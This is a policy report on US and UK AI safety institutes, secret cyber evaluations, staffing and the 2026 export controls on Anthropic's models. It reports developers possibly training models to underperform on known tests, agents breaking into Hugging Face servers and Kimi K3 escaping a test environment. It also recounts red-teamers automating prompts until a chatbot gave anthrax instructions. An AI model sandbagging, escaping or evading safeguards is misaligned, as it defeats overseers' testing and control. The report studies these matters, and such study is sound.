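A detailed cyber evaluation can help criminals choose a model and use it in an attack. It may show which model is best at attacking hospital software, how many attempts it needs and which tricks get past its safeguards. Government testers can learn more about this than ordinary users because they often work with the safeguards removed. The timing of publication also matters, because a hospital may need months to repair a flaw on every machine, and an attacker can exploit any machine that remains unrepaired.

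The benchmark also shows what the government itself can do. Hickok, a critic of the order, accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which exploits American officials can detect. If a foreign intelligence service knew the test covered only certain kinds of attack, it could concentrate on the others.

Another risk is that developers will train their models on a known test. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds tests, says that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they do well on familiar questions without being equally good at new ones. In a security review, a developer might prefer a low score. It could train a model to fail the known questions while retaining most of its hacking ability, or adjust the model repeatedly until it scores just below the threshold. Both are much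 harder if the developer does not know the questions or the threshold.

Secrecy can also protect the organisations that receive a powerful model early. Foreign hackers could use a public list of them to work out where to look for the model. The government gave a more commercial reason in the lawsuit, saying it had compiled the names from developers' confidential customer lists. Developers might well share less with officials who publish such lists.

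All this makes a strong case for hiding test questions, unrepaired flaws and probably the threshold, but a much weaker one for hiding how a company applies for a review, how long officials may take and whether anyone can appeal. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepted that the benchmark might have to be secret but told The Daily Signal, "There is no good reason to hide how the program works." That seems right. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* reports the White House's argument that tests related to national security could contain classified information, which concerns the tests and not the procedure.

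### What officials could publish

The government's actions in June show why companies and their customers want to see the procedure. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Protect Democracy, the company had ninety minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to the senators' letter, the department cited an undisclosed security concern, later described as a narrow jailbreak. The department lifted the last restrictions on 30 June. The senators warned that customers who cannot predict such interruptions may turn to Chinese models.

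Secret rules also make favouritism harder to detect. Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the administration has used its regulatory power to play companies off against one another and has retaliated against AI companies. He works for the organisation that is suing, so he is not a neutral source. But public criteria would also help an honest official, because without them nobody can confirm that politics played no part in a company's exclusion.

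Disclosure also helps technical work. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By the end of August, OpenAI had published a 37-page report on what went wrong. Two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis, based on roughly 1,300 agent transcripts. The public got a detailed account within about six weeks, although OpenAI chose its outside investigators and published after the attack had ended, which is safer than describing a flaw that criminals can still use. Protect Democracy cited the case in its complaint to argue that researchers cannot tell whether the government's review would catch a similar failure.

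The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a way to keep the benchmark secret while letting outside experts check it. It objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It recommends that the defence department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors. These centres already have secure facilities, and because their outside work is limited, they do not depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

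The arrangement would take extra time, but it could catch mistakes like the misplaced password. It would do less to ensure independence from the security agencies, because the centres work under contract to the defence department, which includes the NSA. Cleared reviewers also can't tell the public what they found unless officials agree.

The federation's other proposal would open up more of the process by having NIST publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA. A hospital network could then find out whether it qualifies without learning anything about the threshold. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the federation also called for an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators, because companies now produce safety evaluations themselves or choose the firms that do. Such a body would mainly reduce developers' influence over evaluations.

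Officials could also publish a report in stages. They might first announce that they had tested Heron and describe the general subjects, then add details of the flaws Heron found once defenders had repaired them. The attack instructions could stay secret permanently. If Heron's score would reveal the threshold, officials could omit the score and still report, for example, that Heron's safeguards had failed. Such redactions take work, and an official who releases too much may get into more trouble than one who releases too little. A duty to publish by a fixed date would counter the tendency to withhold information.

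Scale AI's work with CAISI shows that partial publication is practical. In late October the company presented DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. CAISI had helped to develop it, and the government had chosen the subject. Scale described the benchmark and reported that the best models answered about 67 per cent of the questions correctly. It also found that models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. The company withheld the test data so that developers could not train models on it.

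### The British institute kept publishing

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared in July, about a month after the White House had told CAISI to stop. UK AISI and CAISI reported that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out cyberattacks. This warning is useful to companies considering Kimi K3 and includes no instructions for building an exploit. In August, according to Khanna, the model escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet while an outside group was testing it.

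UK AISI has also continued to publish its own research under its security remit. This gives some reason to doubt that a security mandate requires an institute to stop publishing, although the published work does not show how much UK AISI withholds.

Kimi K3 was an easy case, however, because anyone can download the model and a capable attacker could discover its weak safeguards without the institutes' help. A report on an unreleased American model could reveal more, and might upset a developer whose cooperation is voluntary. But the American and British institutes have published such reports before. In late 2024 they published joint findings from pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, including results on cyber abilities. Models have become much better at hacking since then, which is a reason to leave out more of the detail but not much of a reason to stop reporting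 altogether.

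## Staff, clearances and money

CAISI and UK AISI seem to get little of their money from military and intelligence agencies. Most of their senior staff whose careers are public came from universities, AI companies or the civil service. The clearest exception is Adam Beaumont, who was chief AI officer at GCHQ before becoming UK AISI's interim director in 2025.

### What the budget figures cover

CAISI received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, Cummings (2026) calls $55 million the centre's largest allocation ever, but her own breakdown gives CAISI only $10 million of it. The other $45 million pays for AI research and measurement science across NIST, some of which helps CAISI by improving the methods its evaluators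 use.

Transformer, a news site about AI, puts CAISI's funds at about $15 million in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. It adds half of a $10 million loan that CAISI is receiving over two years from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal agencies' technology projects.

These differences probably explain why estimates of the gap between the American and British budgets vary too. UK AISI has about £66 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, or roughly $88 million at the May 2026 exchange rate. That is nearly nine times CAISI's budget if the American figure is $10 million, but just under six times if it is $15 million. ABC News puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's, apparently leaving out the loan. Transformer includes the loan and says the British institute has almost six times as much.

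| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $10 million | CAISI's annual funding from Congress |
| About $15 million | The same, plus one year's half of the loan |
| $55 million | CAISI's $10 million and $45 million for other AI work at NIST |
| $20 million | The annual sum in H.R. 9363, which has not passed |
| £66 million | UK AISI's approximate annual budget |
| £240 million | Money the British government gave UK AISI in 2025, evidently for several years |
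| £360 million | Total government backing for UK AISI, as reported in May 2026 |
| £120 million | Additional money for UK AISI, announced in October 2026 |

Congress keeps CAISI small for reasons that have little to do with security agencies. Michael Kratsios told a House hearing in July that the centre could use more resources. But Transformer reports that House rules prevent a bill from authorising more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, and H.R. 9363 already reaches the ceiling for CAISI.

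In Britain, fear of attacks has helped the institute get more money. When the government announced the extra £120 million, it said that infrastructure, public services and businesses had to withstand cyber and biological threats, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Such money can affect the institute's work even if no security agency controls it, because a director who hopes for another increase has a reason to produce results about cyberattacks and biological weapons, the dangers that persuaded ministers last time.

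CAISI's money could also come through a different agency or department. H.R. 9363 calls for a study of moving it out of NIST while keeping it in the Commerce Department. Two people familiar with the committee's talks told Transformer that some lawmakers had considered other departments, including Energy, State and War. If the centre moved to the War Department, it would have to compete with weapons programmes for money and defend its budget to officials who also want to use the models it tests. Transformer does not expect a move soon.

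### How many people work there

UK AISI had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Transformer reported that summer that the institute had more than three times CAISI's staff. Together, the two reports imply that CAISI had at most about 33 people. This is only an estimate, because the reports may differ on whether to count contractors and visiting researchers. ABC News has since reported departures from CAISI, so the number may now be lower.

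CAISI is so small that if five biologists left, it could lose most of its ability to test whether AI models can help with biological weapons, whatever its mandate. It would then depend more on specialists at the Energy Department's laboratories or on private groups.

### CAISI's three heads in 2026

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director in April 2026 and left after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had him resign after realising he had worked for Anthropic, with which the administration was in conflict. None of the accounts suggests that a security agency asked for his removal.

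His successor, Chris Fall, had a stronger defence background. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) lists several posts at the Office of Naval Research, including acting chief scientist, and a White House job as assistant director for defence programmes. But Fall had also run the Energy Department's Office of Science and spent three years at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. When he took over CAISI, he was already working in the Commerce Department as an adviser to the deputy secretary. His career shows why "defence" and "civilian" are rough labels for American science officials, who often move between the two.

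Fall resigned in July after three months. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reports that the Commerce Department gave no reason, but an official told reporters that everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary. If so, CAISI had a temporary director when the White House told it to stop publishing in June. A director who expects to leave soon, and whose predecessor lasted four days, would find it hard to refuse such an order.

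Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, has been acting head of CAISI since Fall left. He was reportedly assessing candidates for the permanent post in July, but it was still vacant in November. Raman has to run the small testing centre as well as the whole of NIST, so the White House officials who have taken an interest in the centre may have more say in its direction.

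### UK AISI and its director from GCHQ

UK AISI's founding director, Oliver Ilott, was a civil servant. He had run the prime minister's private office, set up the government's COVID strategy team and worked as a Brexit negotiator, according to AI Standards Hub's *Ollie Ilott*. He became interim director general for AI in the science department, and Beaumont replaced him in September 2025.

Beaumont's official biography, *Interim Director*, describes his work on AI threats and on adopting AI across the national security community, and his crisis leadership during major terrorist incidents. Transformer wrote in *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* that his appointment seemed to cement the institute's focus on national security and would probably strengthen its ties to intelligence agencies.

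He cannot have caused the change of remit, because Peter Kyle had announced it seven months earlier. Ministers probably chose him partly because he suited the new remit. The institute also continued to report publicly after he arrived. The Indian Express reported that UK AISI published findings on Mythos Preview in April 2026, six days after Anthropic announced the model, and that the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing. As a former intelligence official, he may have changed less visible things, such as which agencies saw results first.

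By the end of November 2026 UK AISI had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026), who wrote to the prime minister as directors in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. De Zoete had been the prime minister's AI adviser until July 2024 and had led the work to set up the institute. His Oxford Martin School biography, *Henry de Zoete*, also lists time as a special adviser, a political appointee, in the education department. Burnikell joined the government team that became the institute before the Bletchley summit, and later helped lead its research unit. His official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, mentions earlier work on COVID, supply chains and housing for Ukrainian refugees. Neither biography lists a defence or intelligence post, so the government evidently did not reserve the director's job for security officials.

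### Counting the senior posts

The table covers CAISI's heads since April 2026 and all four people known to have directed UK AISI. A person counts as having a security background if a published account of their career includes a post in the armed forces, a defence department, an intelligence agency or a national cyber agency.

| Head | Body and period | Main earlier work | Security background |
|---|---|---|---|
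| Collin Burns | CAISI, April 2026 | Research at Anthropic | None reported |
| Chris Fall | CAISI, April to July 2026 | Naval research, energy science, MITRE | Yes |
| Arvind Raman | CAISI, acting since July 2026 | University engineering | None reported |
| Oliver Ilott | UK AISI, until September 2025 | Civil service | None reported |
| Adam Beaumont | UK AISI, interim from September 2025 | GCHQ | Yes |
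| Henry de Zoete | UK AISI, in post by November 2026 | Advising ministers | None reported |
| Nate Burnikell | UK AISI, in post by November 2026 | Civil service | None reported |

By this count, two of the seven have a security background. Only Beaumont spent most of his career in a security agency, so a stricter definition would reduce the count to one.

The British AI Security Institute's *AISI Team* listed six senior people in 2025: Ilott; Ian Hogarth, the chair; Jade Leung, the technology chief; and the research directors Geoffrey Irving, Christopher Summerfield and Yarin Gal. Hogarth was a technology investor, Leung and Irving had worked at OpenAI, and Summerfield and Gal were Oxford academics. None of the six is known to have come from defence or intelligence. After Beaumont replaced Ilott, one of the six had such a background.

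Less is known about the careers of CAISI's staff. Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety in the summer of 2026, had led work on aligning models at OpenAI. But the three senior officials whom the White House planned to bring in-house remain unnamed, as CNA reported, so their careers cannot be included in any count.

These counts are more likely to undercount intelligence officers than to overcount them, because such people disclose little about their careers. Beaumont's LinkedIn page said only that he had held government roles since 2007. A junior evaluator with the same entry could have worked at GCHQ or in a civilian ministry. The Indian Express reports that UK AISI drew its staff from intelligence agencies, academia and technology companies but gives no numbers, so the share from intelligence agencies could be much higher among ordinary staff than among directors.

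### How clearances select staff

When the British government set up its institute, it wrote in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that only governments could run tests related to national security, because such tests require very sensitive knowledge. Evaluators who use that knowledge need security clearances, and this requirement can exclude good candidates before anyone looks at their work.

Citizenship is the first obstacle in the United States, where foreigners can receive only limited access to classified information, and only in rare cases. Many researchers at American AI companies and universities are not citizens. Britain is more flexible about nationality for many government posts, but its higher levels of vetting normally require several years of residence.

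The wait also discourages candidates, because an investigation for a high-level clearance can take many months, while an AI company can make an offer in weeks. People who already have a clearance can start sooner, and most of them come from the armed forces, intelligence agencies, defence contractors or national laboratories.

Researchers who want to build a reputation may dislike the conditions attached to a clearance. In the United States, people with access to the most sensitive intelligence must submit writing on related subjects for official review before they publish it, even after they leave government. Foreign business partners and close relatives abroad can complicate a clearance investigation. Conflict-of-interest law, which applies with or without a clearance, also creates a problem for people from AI companies. For example, a former OpenAI employee who still owned a large stake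 in the company would usually have to sell it or stay away from tests of OpenAI's models.

Suppose two people apply to help test Heron, the fictional model from earlier sections. One is a Canadian researcher who has spent three years finding ways around the safeguards of language models. The other is a former navy cyber specialist who has a clearance but has rarely worked with such models. The Canadian would probably be the better choice for unclassified tests, but if the job involves the NSA's secret threshold, the navy specialist may be the only one who can do it. The job would then go to the person with the military career even though no security agency had chosen between them.

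The effect depends on how many posts need a clearance. CAISI's instructions of June 2025 cover unclassified evaluations, so much of its work does not need a clearance. Smith (2026), in *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*, summarised a CAISI hiring call for software engineers, AI scientists, biologists and cyber specialists for offices in San Francisco and Washington. The list of skills did not include a clearance. CAISI also invited guest researchers and non-profit partners, who can contribute without becoming federal employees. The classified evaluations in H.R. 9363 would make clearances more important.

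In its job advertisements, UK AISI has typically required a basic identity and criminal-record check, with higher clearance for some posts, and has encouraged foreigners to apply. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks AI models to find weaknesses in their safeguards, is American.

### Staff on loan

An oversight body that cannot wait for new clearances can borrow cleared staff from another agency for a fixed period. This arrangement is called a secondment, or a detail in the US government. The employee takes daily instructions from the host body but remains employed by the home agency and usually returns to it.

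Suppose CAISI needs five people for a classified cyber test in two months, but new clearances take nine months. It could borrow all five from the NSA. If CAISI had 33 staff before they arrived, they would be only five of its 38 people but the whole classified team. Their promotions would still depend on the NSA, so they might hesitate to report that the NSA had chosen a bad threshold. Amy Zegart's work on rivalry among security agencies gives reason to expect this kind of loyalty. But the borrowed staff would know how real attackers work, and CAISI's director could assign a civilian with a clearance to check their conclusions.

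The exchanges that governments have announced do not bring in staff from an intelligence agency. In September 2025 Britain and the United States agreed to exchange talent between their two AI institutes, according to Transformer. Britain's May 2026 agreement with Australia also allows for staff exchanges, according to DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. These arrangements may make the institutes' methods more alike.

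Security agencies could be lending staff without announcing it. NIST has not published how many people from the TRAINS agencies work inside CAISI or who pays them. Beaumont's description as "former chief AI officer" means that he had left that post at GCHQ, but the terms of his departure, and whether he had a right to return, are not public.

### Researchers from AI companies

Officers may matter less than the scarce specialists who know how to test a frontier model. Kratsios told the House hearing that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector, and that he wanted to attract them for "tours of duty", or limited periods in government. Pfeffer and Salancik's theory suggests that people with rare skills like these will have a strong say in how an organisation works.

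Their influence shows in the British institute's tests. In one session, Davies' team asked a chatbot for help making anthrax for use as a weapon. It refused, so they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them instructions. The team also got past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours, according to The Indian Express. The team shares such findings with the companies, which try to fix the weaknesses and report back. An intelligence officer might choose anthrax as the subject, but the researchers decide how to attack the model and what counts as success.

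Staff interests can also keep an institution working on civilian subjects. AIDAQ's *Konstantin Sietzy* describes a British research unit that evaluates frontier models and develops ways to reduce their effects on society. Sietzy leads the unit. Before joining the institute, he spent nearly a decade at McKinsey, where he worked on health security and pandemics, and a short period with the EU AI Office.

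Hiring people from AI companies also risks industry influence. An evaluator who expects to return to an AI company after two years may be reluctant to embarrass a future employer, and people who trained in the same laboratories may overlook the same dangers. Both are reasons to watch industry influence at least as closely as the number of former officers. The White House evidently saw Burns's time at Anthropic as a liability, although the reports contain no evidence that he would have favoured the company.

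Researchers have much less influence once a test is finished. CAISI had Christiano and other respected specialists when the White House stopped its reports in June 2026. Its staff also appear to have tested Anthropic's model days before Commerce Department restrictions took it offline, but Transformer found little sign that the evaluation affected the decision. In Britain, Leung had more direct access to decision-makers, since for about a year she was both UK AISI's technology chief and the prime minister's AI adviser. She left both jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

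## Is security pressure the cause?

CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the Commerce Department's decision to restrict Anthropic's newest models in June 2026. If security agencies drove that decision, that supports the view that their demands dominate oversight. But AI companies were lobbying, President Trump's staff wanted control over AI policy, and the administration disliked regulation and was in open conflict with Anthropic. Any of these could have sidelined CAISI without a request from the NSA or the armed forces.

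All five explanations can be partly true, but they lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | Expected treatment of powerful models | Expected effect on CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Security pressure | Security agencies ask for limits and get them, whichever company made the model | Security agencies take over its decisions and restrict its reports |
| Company interests | Developers obtain quick releases or turn officials against a rival | It survives as a partner that companies know |
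| Presidential control | People close to the president decide case by case | Its managers answer to the White House |
| Hostility to regulation | Officials avoid binding limits | It stays small and has no powers |
| Conflict with Anthropic | Anthropic fares worse than companies with similar models | It loses people with ties to Anthropic |

June 2026 is a useful test because the administration limited models from two rival companies within two weeks.

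### How Fable 5 came off the market

Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, to the general public on 9 June. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release date several times and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of the safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They referred him to Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. According to Hindustan Times' *90-min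 ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, Politico reported instead that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. If so, officials may already have been looking for a problem.

Bessent met Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, to decide what to do. Three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, produced no agreement. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the administration had reviewed Amazon's findings with the NSA, which saw enough evidence of a serious vulnerability. That evening Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. He cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but did not explain why those laws applied, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's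 letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that this was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

Anthropic disputed the evidence in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them too. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research. Anthropic had selected her to see Amazon's report, but the government did not publish a technical case to compare with hers. Semafor reported that officials also suspected a group linked to China of having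 used the same technique. Anthropic replied that nobody had raised this with the company, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model*.

The best evidence for the security explanation comes from before Amazon's discovery. In the spring, Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them abroad, that would receive Mythos, and the administration approved it. The company later told officials it had added about 50 more. The Washington Post, which Herrera and Nolan cite, reported that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. According to the Post, this damaged the security agencies' trust in Anthropic, and the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

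If that report is right, the NSA wanted export controls and got them within days. But wanting them had not been enough to stop the launch. The controls came only after several companies complained and cabinet members took up the matter. The NSA provided an expert opinion that helped justify the order, but Lutnick had the legal power to issue it.

### What CAISI's tests contributed

According to a Politico list relayed by Transformer, the officials who weighed in on the first response were Cairncross, Bessent, Lutnick, Lutnick's under secretary for export controls and three White House aides. None of them worked for CAISI or the NSA. Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, when the models were already offline.

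Talks stalled after two days. Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, though both had taken part in the discussions that led to the ban. On 26 June Anthropic announced that it could give Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations, and four days later Commerce lifted the controls on both models. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) quotes Lutnick as writing that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

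CAISI seems to have mattered more at this stage. Anthropic had trained new classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests, to stop the techniques in Amazon's report. Anthropic said, according to CyberScoop, that CAISI had stress-tested the classifiers and that they blocked the techniques 99.9 per cent of the time. The company had an obvious reason to mention a government test, but the test still gave officials something to rely on when they reversed an embarrassing decision.

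Testing before the launch had not protected Anthropic. The company said that the US government, UK AISI and others had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards. If a company can cooperate with government testers for weeks and still lose its product in an afternoon, other companies have less reason to give CAISI early access and may gain more from building a relationship with the treasury secretary.

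### The limits on GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the Fable order, the White House asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed. The request came from Cairncross's office and the White House science office, according to *White House asks OpenAI to limit early release of GPT 5.6* (Raj, 2026). A source cited in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) said that both the company and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos.

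OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer". He did not object to extensive safety testing but said he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step towards a wider release, which the administration later approved.

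The day after Fable went offline, an administration official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. The limits on GPT-5.6 fit that rule, so the Fable order was probably more than a punishment for one company. They also fit the security explanation, which predicts similar treatment for models of similar ability. But neither office that made the request belongs to the armed forces or an intelligence agency, and the reports don't mention the NSA.

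OpenAI, however, received a request before its launch and could keep serving approved customers, whereas Anthropic received a legal order after its launch and had to disable its models for everyone. Timing explains some of this difference, because officials can ask a company to delay a product but have to recall one that is already on sale. OpenAI had also just seen a rival face consequences for refusing.

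Transformer found that OpenAI's safety document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered and none from CAISI, its American counterpart. CAISI may have reported its findings privately, and companies choose what to include. Still, UK AISI has more visible influence than CAISI on the safeguards of American models.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

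The administration's quarrel with Anthropic began in February 2026 with the contract dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and Anthropic became the first American company to receive the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label.

Anthropic challenged the label in two courts. A federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on the use of AI. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different rule. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform national-security tasks. The majority had "no quarrel" with the California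 judge's conclusions. An official can therefore both want to punish a company and have a real security worry about it, which makes the two motives hard to separate in June as well.

The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) raises the question of whether the Pentagon feud contributed to the Fable order. The administration's allies deny that it did. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official instead blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns. Hostility to Anthropic certainly affected CAISI in April, when the White House removed Collin Burns as its director. But the administration approved the list of 111 Mythos recipients after the feud began, and it lifted the Fable controls after 18 days.

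The feud probably made officials less patient with Amodei when he told them they had misunderstood the problem. But the feud does not explain why they then limited OpenAI's model, or why Order 14409, which applies to every developer, gives the NSA's director the decision on the threshold.

The contract dispute was also about a security demand. The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on what Claude would do for the military, while the NSA reportedly wanted tighter restrictions on who could use Anthropic's models. An oversight body would have had trouble satisfying both.

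### OpenAI, Amazon and David Sacks

Industry had at least two aims and succeeded with only one. OpenAI wanted a stronger CAISI, and in early June it published a policy blueprint that called for giving the centre more resources and responsibilities. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told reporters that CAISI could carry out sophisticated tests and already had relationships with the leading companies, Hindustan Times reported. The administration still told CAISI to stop publishing and left it out of Order 14409's decision on the threshold.

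David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that slow testing could delay new models and hinder innovation. According to the Brennan Center, media reports describe him as instrumental in persuading Trump to hold back the order in May, and he dropped his opposition once the review period fell to 30 days. So an industry ally with no formal power over the order got most of what he wanted on timing, but did not change who would set the threshold.

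The Fable episode fits the company explanation less well. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it stood to lose money if its complaint ruined the company, although it also develops its own models. The names of the five other companies that called are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were competitors seeking an advantage, worried customers or both.

Whom companies choose to call is more informative. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand* reported in 2025 that Lutnick had made CAISI the "primary point of contact" between industry and government for testing commercial AI. A year later, when a large company found a flaw in a frontier model, it told the treasury secretary. Companies can bypass a weak oversight body as easily as security agencies can, and each time they do, they weaken it further.

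### Hostility to regulation

Trump returned to office promising less regulation of AI. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* reports that Trump revoked Biden's AI policies in January 2025, published an action plan against "onerous regulation" that July, and in December ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. This opposition to regulation helps explain why CAISI has no legal powers and why the June 2026 order relies on voluntary cooperation.

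Dislike of regulation alone does not explain the Fable order well. Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed mandatory licensing, his commerce secretary required a licence for two commercial products. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Fortune that this was "on very shaky legal ground", because Congress had not written the export laws for software that people use over the internet. An administration that cared only about avoiding regulation would hardly have taken that legal risk. Its dislike of regulation may still have shaped how it acted. There was no statutory procedure for blocking a dangerous model, so alarmed officials had to use a law intended for something else.

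Spending cuts may also have strengthened the NSA without any lobbying by the agency. The Brennan Center notes that the administration had cut the staff of CISA, the civilian cyber agency, by a third and proposed cutting a further $700 million from its budget, while the NSA had largely been spared such cuts. By June 2026, the government needed cyber experts quickly and had fewer places to find them outside the intelligence agencies.

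### The president and his advisers

Of the four rival explanations, the pull towards the White House best explains who made the June decisions. Bessent does not oversee AI testing, yet he received Amazon's warning and helped decide how to respond. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) partly attributes his influence to the trust of banks and other companies that run critical infrastructure. Wiles, a political strategist who had seldom worked on AI, listened to Bessent's concerns and helped reopen contact with Anthropic. Later in the year, the White House also began to manage some of CAISI's senior staff.

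But Trump did not have a single, well-controlled process, and his advisers were competing for control as much as exercising it on his behalf. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. One company received an order from Commerce and another received a request from two White House offices. Gold found that AI companies were unsure which agency was in charge.

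The NSA can influence these people but does not control them. It had reportedly pressed for the export controls, but Bessent and Wiles worked to end them. Parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 that month because of the White House's limits. Order 14409 gives the NSA's director formal authority over the threshold, but no public report describes him winning a dispute with the president's senior staff over the release of a model.

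Fear of attacks still gave these officials their reason to act. Without Mythos's cyber abilities, Bessent would have had little reason to take an interest in AI testing, and Lutnick would have had no national-security grounds for his letter. But White House politics determined who intervened and how long the limits lasted.

### The European list of dangers

The European Union gives security agencies a much smaller role in AI oversight. Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes purely military, defence and national security uses. A company that sells one model to both banks and an army must still follow the Act's rules for general-purpose models, but the Act does not cover a targeting system that the army builds from that model. The AI Office, which enforces those rules, is part of a civilian department, the Commission's Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology.

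Yet the Office works with a list of dangers familiar to intelligence officers. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that developers can follow to show they comply with the Act. Its chapter on the most capable models requires developers to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. Independent experts, many of them academics, led the drafting, and hundreds of companies, researchers and civil society groups commented.

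So a civilian regulator can take on security risks without putting a security agency in charge. It has good civilian reasons to, because a pandemic or a power cut harms the public whoever causes it. The drafters also drew on the same research as the British and American institutes, and under DiMaggio and Powell's theory, people with similar training would produce similar lists. The European list is more than a copy of the American one, since its fourth risk, manipulation, is missing from the "demonstrable risks" that Lutnick gave CAISI.

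The exclusion in Article 2(3) is itself a form of security influence. European governments did not want the EU to regulate their armies and intelligence services, and the Act prevents this, much as Amy Zegart's account would suggest. The AI Office has considerable independence from security agencies, but in return it has no authority over some of the most dangerous uses of AI.

### Japan and China

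Japan founded its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which the economy ministry oversees. From the start, the government involved the defence ministry, the national police and the National Security Secretariat, along with civilian ministries such as those for science and digital affairs. The institute has no power to compel developers. In its first year it published guides to evaluating and red-teaming AI systems.

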